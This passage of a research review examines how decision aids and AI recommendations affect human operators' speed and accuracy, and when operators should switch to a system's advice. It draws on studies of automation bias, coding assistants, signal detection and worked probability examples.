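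The objection about the valve is strong when applied to what happens if an aid breaks down, but the same feature makes the experiment more useful for testing whether guidance from a working aid hinders operators. Experienced operators had a real problem to solve and a working aid that guided them through procedures, and there was no sign that more guidance made them slower or less effective. The evidence is still limited because few crews took part.

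*Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.), another study of a complex setting, also found benefits from automation. Workload fell as the level of automation rose, in both normal and disrupted conditions, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation.

The researchers who developed the levels have defended them. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others would address some of Kaber's own doubts about using it in design. In 2018, Kaber and Endsley each replied to critics who consider the levels unscientific or useless. According to the summary in *Human-AI Teaming*, by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, they argued that the levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and offer a systematic way to study how automation affects people, that a system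 can move between levels as it runs, and that designers have to decide how to divide the work in any case.

Most of this defends the levels as a vocabulary. Jamieson and Skraaning could accept that defense without believing that the levels predict anything. Only the point about systematic study concerns prediction, and whether the levels predict anything depends on results from realistic settings, which are still few and mixed. Wickens and colleagues themselves call it an open issue whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex systems in real workplaces.

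In 2022, the National Academies committee largely sided with Kaber and Endsley and included the lumberjack effect among the findings relevant to AI. It expected AI to be most useful, and least likely to leave people out of the loop, when it helps them understand a situation. It was more guarded about AI meant to improve decisions. The committee thought these systems may be useful if people can easily understand the basis for a recommendation, but warned that recommendations could still bias them.

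## How does a recommendation take time and attention from the task?

Most of the experiments described so far measured performance over a whole trial, which can show that an aid took up the operator's time but not which steps took it. Following a single recommendation makes those steps easier to see. Suppose the operator in the box task is about to pick one box when the computer proposes another. The operator has to notice the proposal, read it and compare it with their own choice. Because the two differ, they also have to choose between them. By the time they return to the rest of the task, the other boxes have moved closer to the deadline.

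Noticing a recommendation, reading it and returning to the task all take time, so a recommendation can save time only by replacing some of the operator's own thinking. An operator who reads it before working out an answer may skip most of that work, either by accepting the recommendation outright or by checking one option instead of searching through several. If the operator has already chosen, there is no thinking left to skip, so the recommendation may make the decision better but not faster. A recommendation that would have saved time can therefore add time if it arrives two seconds later.

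### Noticing and reading

A recommendation starts to take time and attention before the operator has read it. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a draft chapter on military command systems by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, cites a 1996 experiment in which people lost time and accuracy when they switched tasks, and also when they only reconsidered whether to switch. Text scrolling in a chat window can do similar harm, because the operator has to decide whether it needs attention. An operator who has learned to ignore recommendations probably still loses a little time or attention to each one.

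Some of the best data on reading time come from writing tasks rather than control tasks. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote a short opinion piece about social media. Some of the writers had an assistant that suggested text when they stopped typing for about two seconds and removed the suggestion when they resumed. The assistant used a GPT-3-generation model, which is now very old, and the researchers had told it to take a side.

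Writers with the assistant took about 31 percent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. If the borrowed text had saved time in proportion to its length, they would have finished about 83 seconds sooner rather than about 20. Suggestions were on the screen for around 110 seconds per session. Bhat and colleagues estimated that someone writing alone would normally have paused for 72 of those seconds, and attributed at least 37 to 42 seconds to evaluating suggestions.

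People also read many suggestions that they don't use. According to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), programmers accept about 30 percent of the completions that JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, shows them through its cloud service. For every completion they accept, they see more than two that they don't, so the time saved by the accepted one has to make up for the time spent looking at all of them.

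A similar calculation applies to phone keyboards. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text* (2026) cites a finding that selecting a suggested word can take up to three times as long as an ordinary keystroke. Using the suggestion saves time only if checking the list and selecting from it takes less time than typing the remaining letters.

Operators can also spend too long on a piece of information. Cummings and her co-authors describe an experiment in which people who controlled several drones with an aid that predicted busy periods became fixated on perfecting an uncertain future schedule and neglected problems that were already certain. The aid's forecasts were status information, but a recommendation about a later step could easily have the same effect.

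### Comparing and resolving a disagreement

The time the comparison takes depends partly on how clear the advice is. In 1990, Selcon reported two studies of navigation decisions in which a computer supplied probabilities for the options. People decided faster and felt more confident when the probabilities were clearly separated than when they were nearly equal.

Probabilities of 90 and 10 percent work much like a recommendation, but with 52 and 48 percent the operator has something to read and still has the whole decision to make. Seeing that the decision is close may also prompt the operator to think harder. That extra thought is often wasted. If two routes are almost equally likely to be right, and a mistake would be equally bad either way, the operator loses little by picking one at once, unless they have information the computer lacks. Greater confidence helps only if the probabilities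 are accurate, since a confidently wrong system would presumably speed up bad decisions too.

How a system asks for a response can matter as much as its advice. Mahoney and Houpt (2019), in *Effects of Decision Type and Aid Accuracy on User Performance*, analysed data from 44 students who judged whether bars were short or long, as if inspecting manufactured parts. In some conditions, an aid suggested an answer and the student chose "short" or "long" directly. In others, the student had to agree or disagree with the aid. Both forms gave the same information, and the aid was right either 95 or 80 percent of the time.

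Mahoney and Houpt predicted that agreeing or disagreeing with the aid would be slower than choosing directly, because students have to make their own judgement and then compare it with the aid's. Students were slower only with the less accurate aid, where median response time rose from 657 to 811 milliseconds for easy bars and from 692 to 834 for hard ones. With the 95 percent aid, they were slightly faster when they agreed or disagreed (657 milliseconds for both easy and hard bars) than when they chose directly (669 for easy bars and 693 for hard ones).

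The times for individual students help to explain this. With the more accurate aid, some students agreed very quickly whatever it recommended, while others took about as long as they did when choosing directly. The quick students were deferring to the aid instead of making the comparison, and their speed hid any delay among the students who were still checking.

Mahoney and Houpt also fitted a model in which evidence for each answer builds up steadily until one answer reaches a threshold. When students had to agree or disagree with the 80 percent aid, evidence built up more slowly than with no aid, and they needed more of it before responding. With the 95 percent aid, evidence built up faster and they needed less. But the model treats all students as alike, so the lower threshold may simply reflect how many of them agreed without looking.

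The 0.15-second delay was more than a fifth of the time these decisions took. The experiment cannot show whether a six-second decision would be delayed by the same 0.15 seconds or by the same proportion, which would be more than a second. The delay should stay small if it comes from translating "short" into "agree", but it should grow with the difficulty of the decision if it comes from weighing two judgements against each other.

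### Returning to the task

A recommendation may keep taking time and attention from the task after the operator has dealt with it. Researchers who study interruptions measure the resumption lag, which is the time between the end of an interruption and the first action on the original task. According to one theory, called memory for goals, a suspended goal fades from memory unless the person rehearses it or sees something that reminds them of it. Remembering the goal works well when the task doesn't change during the interruption, but if the task keeps changing, what the operator remembers is soon out of date, and they may have to reassess the situation.

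*Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues, 2015) tested whether support tools help people handle interruptions. Sixty-two students defended a simulated Canadian frigate. They used five pieces of information to classify each aircraft on a radar screen as hostile, uncertain or non-hostile, judged how soon the hostile ones would arrive, and launched missiles at them. One group had no support tool, a second had a timeline of when each aircraft would reach the ship, and a third had a table that logged every change in the aircraft. In half of the four-minute scenarios, the display went blank for 24 seconds while the student answered three questions and the aircraft kept moving.

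Both tools made recovery slower. After the interruption, students took an average of 2.1 seconds to take their first action with no tool, 3.0 seconds with the timeline and 2.6 seconds with the table. Students without a tool were back to their earlier pace of decisions between 20 and 40 seconds after the interruption. Those with a tool still seemed slower at that point, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

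Students with the timeline also defended the ship less well, destroying hostile aircraft closer to it. Students with the table tended to do the same, but the difference was not statistically significant. The harm also occurred in scenarios without interruptions, and it did not shrink with practice during the experiment. Yet both tools had improved situation awareness in earlier work with the same simulation.

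Reading the tools cannot explain much of this, because students spent only 5 to 7 percent of the 40 seconds after an interruption looking at them. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest that having a tool on the screen adds to the operator's load, since the operator has to keep deciding whether to consult it. They also suspect that overloaded students concentrated on one part of the screen and neglected the rest. After an interruption, 117 of 165 recorded first glances went to the edge of the radar when there was no tool, compared with only 3 of 314 when there was one. The extra panel also changed the layout of the screen, which may partly explain such a large difference.

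Neither tool recommended anything, so this is evidence about status information. It shows that adding something to the screen can take attention from the task even when there is no advice to disagree with. The tools also replaced little work, because students still had to classify every aircraft themselves. A recommendation takes attention too, but it is more likely to help enough to make up for it, as the diagnoses did in the life-support experiment.

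Studies of interruptions may also overestimate how long operators take to return to the task after a recommendation. The students on the frigate could not see the task for 24 seconds, whereas a recommendation usually leaves the task in view and concerns the same decision. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times for programmers of 10 to 15 minutes when fixing bugs and up to an hour for work on architecture or security. Recovery cannot take that long after every suggestion, since the writers studied by Bhat and colleagues worked with suggestions in sessions of about four minutes and still finished slightly sooner than people writing without them.

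*The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* notes that very few studies have interrupted people whose main task was to choose from a set of options with uncertain outcomes, which is the case that matters most here. Warning people before an interruption does seem to help, but recommendations often arrive without warning. In experiments by Vachon, one of Hodgetts's co-authors, people who were warned resumed their task faster and made faster decisions afterwards, according to Scientifique en chef du Québec's *Solutions for effective task resumption*.

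### Unprompted suggestions from coding assistants

More recent evidence comes from coding assistants, many of which now offer help the programmer did not ask for. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025), 18 programmers used three versions of an assistant that ran on GPT-4. One version mostly waited for requests. The other two also intervened unprompted, for example when the programmer finished a block of code or ran the program.

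Programmers spent an average of 34.5 seconds interpreting each response from the version that waited, compared with 19.8 and 18.7 seconds for the versions that intervened. However, they felt more disrupted by the versions that intervened, rating the disruption 4.6 and 3.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.6 for the version that waited. Tasks took just under 17 minutes on average, with no significant difference between versions. Programmers interpreted each response faster but did not finish measurably sooner, perhaps because unprompted help gave them more to read. With 18 participants, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest reduction in task time.

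Programmers engaged with 53 percent of the 398 unprompted interventions and ignored or missed 35 percent. The other 12 percent were disruptions, in which the programmer turned to the assistant's action, found it unhelpful, and dismissed or reversed it. Disruptions were most common while programmers were writing code they had already planned. They were much rarer during debugging, when programmers had often just run the program and wanted to know what had gone wrong.

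An interruption may be most disruptive when it comes during a pause in typing. The assistant's rule of intervening after a long period without activity worked badly. The rule assumed that an inactive programmer had attention to spare, but participants said that they were usually thinking hard at those moments. The writing assistant in the study by Bhat and colleagues also waited for a pause, and writers said that some suggestions arrived before they had finished forming their own ideas.

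In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) observed 15 professional developers at their normal work for five days. The developers engaged with 52 percent of the suggestions that followed a commit, when a programmer records a finished piece of work. When the AI assistant made a new suggestion just after they had declined one of its edits, they engaged with 31 percent and dismissed 62 percent.

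Kuo and colleagues also found that developers took 45.4 seconds to interpret unprompted suggestions and 101.4 seconds for ones they had requested. This is weak evidence that unprompted advice is easier to absorb. The researchers point out that the unprompted suggestions were more often patches developers could apply directly, while 42 percent of the requested ones were example code that needed adapting. The timer also stopped only when the developer accepted or copied a suggestion, so it left out time spent reading advice and then rejecting it, which is the time most likely to be wasted.

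*Need Help?* (2024) compared unprompted suggestions with an ordinary chat assistant in an experiment with 65 students. The share of tests that the students' code passed was 12 to 18 percent higher with unprompted suggestions. But the chat assistant could not see the students' code, so the gain may have come from better-informed advice rather than from its timing.

The experiment also compared two versions of the unprompted assistant, one that waited at least 20 seconds between suggestions and a more persistent one that waited 5 seconds and showed more suggestions at once. Students opened more of the persistent version's suggestions, 9.5 per task against 6.4, but copied fewer of them, 2.1 against 3.1. Neither difference was statistically significant. Students' preferences did differ significantly, with 90 percent preferring the less persistent version to ordinary chat and only 47 percent preferring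 the persistent one, which many found distracting.

Repeating a suggestion is harder to justify, because it takes the programmer's attention without giving any new information. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports a test in which Microsoft's developers stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again. Dismissals per user fell by 22.4 percent with no change to the underlying model. Waiting longer before showing a suggestion may help too. In a field test described in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), delays that adapted to the programmer's behaviour raised acceptance from 4.9 to 18.6 percent. Neither test measured time directly, but both suggest that assistants had been showing programmers many suggestions they did not want to read.

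### When is advice worth the time it takes?

Advice that takes time may still be worth having if it prevents enough errors. The table below uses invented numbers for an operator who always has another decision waiting.

| | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Decisions in ten minutes | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 6 | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| Slow advice | 8.3 | 88% | 72 | 64 |
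| Quick advice | 5 | 88% | 120 | 106 |

Slow and quick advice improve accuracy by the same amount. With slow advice, the operator has to read and compare as well as deliberate, and makes 16 fewer correct decisions than without advice. Quick advice replaces some of the deliberation, and the operator makes 26 more.

The number of correct decisions an operator makes equals the time available divided by the time per decision, multiplied by accuracy. Under constant time pressure, advice therefore increases the number of correct decisions only if it raises accuracy by a larger proportion than it raises the time per decision. Suppose an operator takes 6 seconds per decision without advice and is right 80 percent of the time. Advice that raises accuracy to 88 percent, an improvement of one tenth, helps only if each decision takes less than 6.6 seconds. With perfect advice, the limit would be 7.5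 seconds. For an operator who was already right 95 percent of the time, perfect advice would have to add less than about a third of a second.

Mahoney and Houpt's results allow a rough test of the rule on real data. The next table shows correct answers per minute of responding, calculated from their mean accuracies and median response times. The rates exclude the gaps between bars, so only the comparisons are meaningful.

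| Help from the aid | Easy bars | Hard bars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 70 |
| Suggestion, 95% accurate | 82 | 75 |
| Agree or disagree, 95% accurate | 85 | 82 |
| Suggestion, 80% accurate | 78 | 68 |
| Agree or disagree, 80% accurate | 61 | 56 |

The 95 percent aid helped in both forms. The 80 percent aid made little difference as a plain suggestion, but students who had to agree or disagree with it gave at least a fifth fewer correct answers per minute than with no aid. Their accuracy on the hard bars was slightly higher with the aid (77.5 percent) than without it (75.8 percent), so a study that reported only accuracy would have made the aid look mildly helpful.

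The box task nearly meets the rule's conditions, so the options could cause a drop like the one found in 1999 under joint option generation if the time spent reading them outweighed their benefit.

The rule fails when errors do serious harm, because it counts only correct decisions. Suppose that each error in the invented example cancels the benefit of three correct decisions. The unaided operator makes 80 correct decisions and 20 errors, for a net score of 20. With slow advice, the operator makes about 64 correct decisions and 9 errors, for a net score of about 38. Slow advice gives the better score once each error cancels more than about one and a half correct decisions. In air traffic control or medicine, an error can do far more harm than that.

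Slow advice can help when the operator has time to spare. If a decision arrives every 15 seconds, the same operator can handle all 40 that arrive in ten minutes, with or without advice. Slow advice then raises the number of correct decisions from 32 to about 35, and the extra 2.3 seconds come out of time the operator would have spent waiting. Many supervisory jobs alternate between quiet periods and bursts of work, so the same advice could be worth reading for most of a shift but harmful in the busiest few minutes.

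Time per decision may not measure all the time and attention that advice takes. In the frigate experiment, the average time per decision over a whole scenario did not differ significantly between the groups, yet students with the timeline defended the ship less well. An operator with several tasks can maintain speed on the one the researcher is timing while falling behind on another.

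## When should an operator change their mind?

Recommendations lead to better decisions when operators change their minds in the right cases. When an operator drops a correct decision for a wrong one, the mistake is clear in hindsight, but the operator could not see it at the time. They knew roughly how often they and the system tend to be right, and perhaps how sure they felt about the case. It is fair to judge them by how well they used that knowledge.

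### Disagreeing over a yes-or-no question

Suppose the operator is right with probability h and the system with probability a. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the operator is no more likely to be wrong when the system is wrong. With only two possible answers, a disagreement means that exactly one of them is right. The operator is right and the system wrong with probability h(1 − a), and the reverse happens with probability a(1 − h). After a disagreement, the probability that the operator is right is therefore:

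h(1 − a) / (h(1 − a) + a(1 − h))

In the earlier example, where the operator is right 80 percent of the time and the system 90 percent, this comes to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 0.31, so switching is reasonable. If the operator is right 95 percent of the time, the result is 0.68 and they should keep their own answer.

| Operator is right | System is right | Chance the operator is right if they agree | Chance the operator is right if they disagree |
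|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 86% | 73% |
| 80% | 90% | 97% | 31% |
| 95% | 90% | 99% | 68% |

In every row, a disagreement should make the operator less sure, even where they should keep their decision. Self-doubt is a mistake only when confidence falls too far, or when it leads the operator to drop a decision they should have kept. Agreement should make the operator more sure, and over many cases the rises and falls cancel out. An operator who loses confidence after disagreements but doesn't regain it after agreements will end up with too little.

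### Choosing which disagreements to win

The formula gives more than one half exactly when h is greater than a. An operator who knows only the two accuracy rates should therefore always side with whichever is right more often, and the two together will then be right no more often than the more accurate one alone.

To do better than the system alone, the operator needs to know something about the particular case. In 100 cases with the 80 percent operator and the 90 percent system, both are right in 72 and they disagree in 26. An operator who always switches to the system's answer gets 18 of those 26 right, for a total of 90. The total exceeds 90 only if the operator gets more than 18 of them right, and it could reach 98 if the operator got all 26 right.

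Confidence can help an operator decide when to switch. Suppose an operator gets 98 percent of cases right in the easy half and 62 percent in the hard half, while the system is right 90 percent of the time in both. An operator who can tell easy cases from hard ones should keep their own answer on the easy cases and follow the system on the hard ones, which makes the final answer right 94 percent of the time. Even this policy produces about three harmful switches in every 100 cases, so a count of harmful switches is not enough to conclude that an operator is using advice badly.

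Using an aid selectively can reduce accuracy when the operator cannot tell good advice from bad. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013; first presented in 1989) describes a hypothetical operator who is right 60 percent of the time alone and has an aid that is right 70 percent of the time. The operator considers every recommendation and accepts half of them at random. Rejecting one leaves less time to solve the problem, so accuracy in those cases drops to 40 percent. Overall accuracy is 55 percent, which is worse than if the operator had accepted every recommendation or ignored them all. But Lehner and colleagues calculated that the same operator would be right 74 percent of the time if they could predict with 70 percent accuracy whether they would solve a problem alone, and used the aid only when they expected to fail.

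Operators who know how reliable their own judgement is can still go wrong when deciding whether to follow a recommendation. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) studied parties with calibrated confidence, who are right in 70 percent of the cases where they are 70 percent sure. They proved that any fixed rule for combining such judgements into a yes-or-no answer will sometimes do worse than every party alone, unless the rule almost always sides with the same party. However, it is always safe to defer to a calibrated party who is completely certain.

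An operator's confidence does not show where the system goes wrong. If all the system's errors in the example fell on the hard cases, it would be right on every easy case and on 80 percent of the hard ones. If the operator kept their own answers on the easy cases, the pair would be right 89 percent of the time, one percentage point below the system alone. Peng and colleagues conclude that a pair can be sure of a gain only if their errors are independent or if someone has learned how the errors overlap.

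### Combining the strength of the evidence

Signal detection theory treats confidence more precisely. Suppose an operator has to judge whether a picture made of blue and orange dots is mostly blue or mostly orange. Each picture gives the operator an impression of how orange it is. Mostly orange pictures look more orange on average, but impressions vary, so some mostly blue pictures look more orange than some mostly orange ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions for the two kinds of picture, measured in standard deviations of the impressions. An operator with a sensitivity of zero is guessing. An operator who favors neither answer is right about 77 percent of the time at a sensitivity of 1.5, 84 percent at 2.0 and 93 percent at 3.0.

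If the system reports how strong its evidence is, the operator can average that with their own impression, giving more weight to the more sensitive source. When the variation in the two is independent, some of it cancels out, and the best possible combined sensitivity is then the square root of the sum of the squared sensitivities. Sensitivities of 1.5 and 2.0 give √(2.25 + 4), or 2.5, which means being right about 89 percent of the time. The weights don't have to be exact, since equal weights give 2.47.

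A yes-or-no recommendation is less useful because it doesn't show whether the call was narrow or obvious. The best result in this example falls from 2.5 to about 2.3, by an approximation from Meyer and Kuchar (2020), *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*. To reach it, the operator should require less evidence for "orange" when the system recommends orange, and more when it recommends blue.

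The benefit of combining the operator's and the aid's judgments is largest when the two are about equally sensitive. An operator with a sensitivity of 1 and an aid with a sensitivity of 2 can reach a combined sensitivity of only about 2.06. Meyer and Kuchar point out that, with so little to gain, an operator who gives the aid slightly too little weight can make the pair perform worse than the aid alone.

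### How close do people come?

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) tested 113 people against this ideal in three experiments with pictures of blue and orange dots. In the aided trials, an aid that was right 93 percent of the time gave its answer before each picture. Participants knew how accurate the aid was, and after each picture they learned whether they had been right. In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence.

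Participants were right about 84 percent of the time on their own and 90 percent with the aid. They would have been right 93 percent of the time if they had always followed the aid, and about 96 percent if they had made ideal use of the numbers. On average, the aid raised their sensitivity by 0.54 but left it 1.00 short of the ideal. Bartlett and McCarley also calculated what participants would have achieved with simpler strategies.

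| Strategy for combining the two judgements | Predicted sensitivity compared with actual |
|---|---|
| Weight each by its sensitivity | 1.00 higher |
| Weight both equally | 0.92 higher |
| Make the best use of a yes-or-no answer | 0.69 higher |
| Answer "orange" if either judgement is orange | 0.46 higher |
| Leave every decision to the more sensitive party | 0.29 higher |
| Follow the aid as often as it is right, 93% of the time | 0.11 higher |
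| Toss a coin after each disagreement | 0.27 lower |

Following the aid 93 percent of the time, a strategy called probability matching, came closest. But participants probably weren't using it, because their answers leaned toward the aid's much less than the strategy predicts. Two other explanations fitted the data about equally well. Participants may have adjusted how much evidence they required, but not by enough, or each person may have deferred to the aid at their own fixed rate, anywhere from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley think insufficient adjustment is more plausible, because the alternative implies that people have no common tendency. The difference matters because people who adjust the evidence they require will keep their own answer mostly when they are sure of it, while people who defer at a fixed rate will do so however sure they are.

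Participants also seem to have ignored the numbers. The aid raised sensitivity by 0.55 in the experiment without numbers, and by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments with them. The aid's answer came before the picture, so participants had no decision of their own to abandon. The experiments show that people gave good advice too little weight, but they do not measure self-doubt.

Several later experiments found a similar shortfall. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), people looked for knives in X-ray images with a 93 percent accurate aid, and the coin toss came closest to matching their performance. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2020) compared aids that were right 60, 85 and 96 percent of the time. People made nearly ideal use of the worst aid, because the ideal was to give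 it very little weight, but used the better ones very inefficiently. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), with 127 participants, also found the largest shortfall with the most reliable aid, and with the hardest task. Apparently, people don't rely more on an aid when it is more accurate or when the task is harder.

Some evidence is more encouraging. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, describe a 2022 experiment by Tejeda and colleagues in which people's strategy for relying on an AI was close to the best possible. They took into account their own confidence, the AI's stated confidence and its overall accuracy. Practice alone cannot explain the difference between these people and Bartlett and McCarley's participants, because both groups had many chances to decide whether to rely on the AI.

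### Shared errors

Operators and systems often work from the same information, so they tend to make some of the same mistakes. Suppose the operator is right in 80 cases out of 100, the system is right in 90, and both are wrong in 6, instead of the 2 expected if their errors were independent. They now disagree in 18 cases, and the operator is right in 4 of them, or 22 percent. With two options, siding with whichever is more accurate overall is still the best simple rule, however much the errors overlap. But agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, since the shared answer is correct 93 percent of the time instead of 97. Combining their judgments can also help less, because at least one of them is right in only 94 cases instead of 98.

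Operators who overlook the overlap between the system's evidence and their own can be worse off with advice than without it. Suppose a technician hears a noise that points to the correct repair and sees a gauge that points to the wrong one, and the noise is slightly stronger evidence. A system that reads only the gauge recommends the wrong repair. If the technician treats this recommendation as new evidence, they count the gauge twice and switch to the wrong repair. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses this double counting mathematically. In its model, when the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes decisions worse, and AI helps only once it is capable enough. When the overlap is high, it is always better to leave the decision to either the person or the AI alone.

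People can still correct some of the errors that current AI models make. On seven of eight datasets in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of people corrected more of Sonnet 4.6's errors than a second model did, although the committees were less accurate overall than either model. But cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong can be hard to find. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that the reverse was much more common on most of its datasets.

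### More options and unequal stakes

Suppose a question has five options instead of two, and wrong answers are spread evenly among them. If the operator is right half the time and the system 60 percent of the time, then when they disagree, the operator is right in 31 percent of cases, the system in 46 percent and neither in 23 percent. The system is still more likely to be right than the operator, but if there is time, it may be worth considering the other three options. Agreement is stronger evidence that the answer is correct than it is with two options, because two parties who err independently are unlikely to pick the same wrong answer.

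When one kind of error is much worse than the other, the operator should sometimes defer to the system even though they are probably right. Suppose an operator who is right 95 percent of the time thinks a pump is sound, but a system that is right 90 percent of the time recommends shutting it down. If faulty and sound pumps are equally common, the chance of a fault is 32 percent. If running a faulty pump costs ten times as much as stopping a sound one, the operator should stop the pump whenever the chance of a fault is above about 9 percent, so they should follow the recommendation. If the operator instead suspects a fault and the system recommends keeping the pump running, the operator should stop it anyway, even if they are right only 80 percent of the time.

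The frequency of faults matters just as much as the costs. If only one pump in a hundred is faulty, the chance of a fault in the original disagreement is about half a percent, and the operator should keep the pump running. In Meyer and Kuchar's analysis, the costs and the frequency of faults determine how much evidence the operator should require before acting, but how far a recommendation should change that amount depends only on the system's reliability.

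### When the system's accuracy is unknown

An operator with a new system may have only a rough idea of how accurate it is. Suppose they think it equally likely that the system is right 70 percent of the time or 95 percent. For a single decision, they can use the average, 82.5 percent. An operator who is right 80 percent of the time would then be right in about 46 percent of disagreements, so they have little to gain by switching. A disagreement should also raise their estimate of the chance that the system is right only 70 percent of the time, from 50 to 62 percent.

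Operators can learn more about a system's accuracy from cases in which they are nearly certain of the answer. Steyvers and Kumar cite experiments in which people used such cases to judge an AI's accuracy without being told which answers were correct. The method depends on the operator's confidence being justified. An overconfident operator will count some of the system's correct answers as errors, and may then ignore the system when they most need help.

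## Does advice make people doubt and abandon decisions that were right?

People often change a decision when a system recommends something else, and some of the decisions they abandon were right. There is much less evidence that advice makes them less confident. In several recent experiments, average confidence stayed about the same or rose after people saw an AI's answer, even though many of them switched to it. Frequent switching isn't necessarily poor judgement, since someone who is less accurate than the system should often switch.

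### Three ways to reach the same wrong answer

Suppose three technicians look after three identical, sound pumps, and a system wrongly recommends shutting each pump down. All three follow the recommendation. The first had decided the pump was sound, but lost confidence after reading the recommendation and changed the decision. The second had made the same decision and is still just as sure of it, but follows the system out of habit. The third was busy with another job and had not looked at the pump.

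Only the first technician doubted their own judgment. The second deferred to the system, and the third had not made a decision. Displaying the system's confidence level might have helped the first technician, but the third needed time to look at the pump.

| What happened | First decision | Confidence in it after the advice | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-doubt | Right | Lower | Wrong |
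| Deference despite a judgement | Right | Unchanged | Wrong |
| No judgement formed | None | Nothing to rate | Wrong |

A researcher who records only the final decision cannot tell the three errors apart. Doing so requires recording each person's decision and confidence rating both before and after the advice. Asking people to recall their reasoning later is a poor substitute. In one simulator experiment, pilots who described their decisions afterwards were prone to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

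Even experiments that record all of this usually don't measure how confident people who changed their answer still are in their first one. After the advice, researchers tend to ask how confident people are in their final answer. People who kept their first answer are therefore also rating their original decision, but people who switched are rating only the new answer. Confidence in the first decision has probably fallen furthest among those who switched, so the usual measure misses self-doubt where it is likely to be greatest. Researchers could fix this by asking everyone to rate their first answer again, whatever they finally chose.

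### Following an aid against the instruments

The best-known early evidence that people follow wrong advice comes from a simulated flight experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each flew eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do, while the others had only the map and the gauges.

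Students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right. The aid did not announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. On average, students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid.

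The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who didn't. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events that the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the twelve that it got wrong. This overall benefit is easy to miss because the abstract of the 1999 paper reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true only for the events on which the aid failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about modern cockpits.

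None of these results shows that students doubted themselves, because nobody recorded what they thought before an instruction appeared or how confident they were. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, the gauges often showed that no action was needed, so a student who was busy with the joystick may not have made any decision. Students who followed more wrong instructions were more likely to agree that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and waypoints. This suggests that they deferred to the aid, although Skitka asked about responsibility only after the flights.

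Skitka then tried to find out whether people had failed to check the instruments, or had checked them but trusted the aid more. Two hundred other students read one of three scenarios about flying a plane with a damaged engine, driving a car that might be overheating, or supervising a nuclear reactor. In each scenario the computer and the gauges disagreed, and Skitka varied how reliable each was. Students showed no general preference for either source. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the averages for the three scenarios were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04.

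Skitka concluded from the scenario results that students in the flight task had followed wrong instructions because they did not check the gauges. This evidence is indirect, because the scenarios showed students both readings at once and gave them nothing else to do. Checking also does not always stop people from following wrong advice. In Manzey's life-support experiment, most of the operators who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed to reject it.

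In the car and reactor scenarios, where one source recommended acting and the other implied doing nothing, students leaned toward acting, especially when inaction was dangerous or action carried little risk. The aid in the flight task consistently recommended acting, so some students may have pressed a button because it seemed safer than doing nothing, rather than because they doubted a decision or trusted the aid.

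In a further experiment with the flight task, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Having a partner to help watch the gauges made no measurable difference to the number of wrong instructions they followed. Showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction also made no measurable difference, and neither did telling students during training that they must check. Only training that explained the two kinds of error and how to prevent them helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training.

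A partner should have helped students who had read the gauges correctly but doubted their own reading. Having a partner didn't help, so the result fits a failure to check the gauges better than it fits self-doubt. But the partners also had arithmetic problems to solve, so they may not have looked at the gauges either.

### Does low confidence lead people to hand over control?

Skitka's students never rated their confidence, but operators in earlier research on industrial control did. Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reported four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to three automatic controllers. They rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

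After a fault, operators' trust dropped and recovered gradually over several trials. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's leaning toward or against automation explained 61 to 87 percent of the variation in how much operators used the controllers. Operators monitored a controller more often when they did not trust it.

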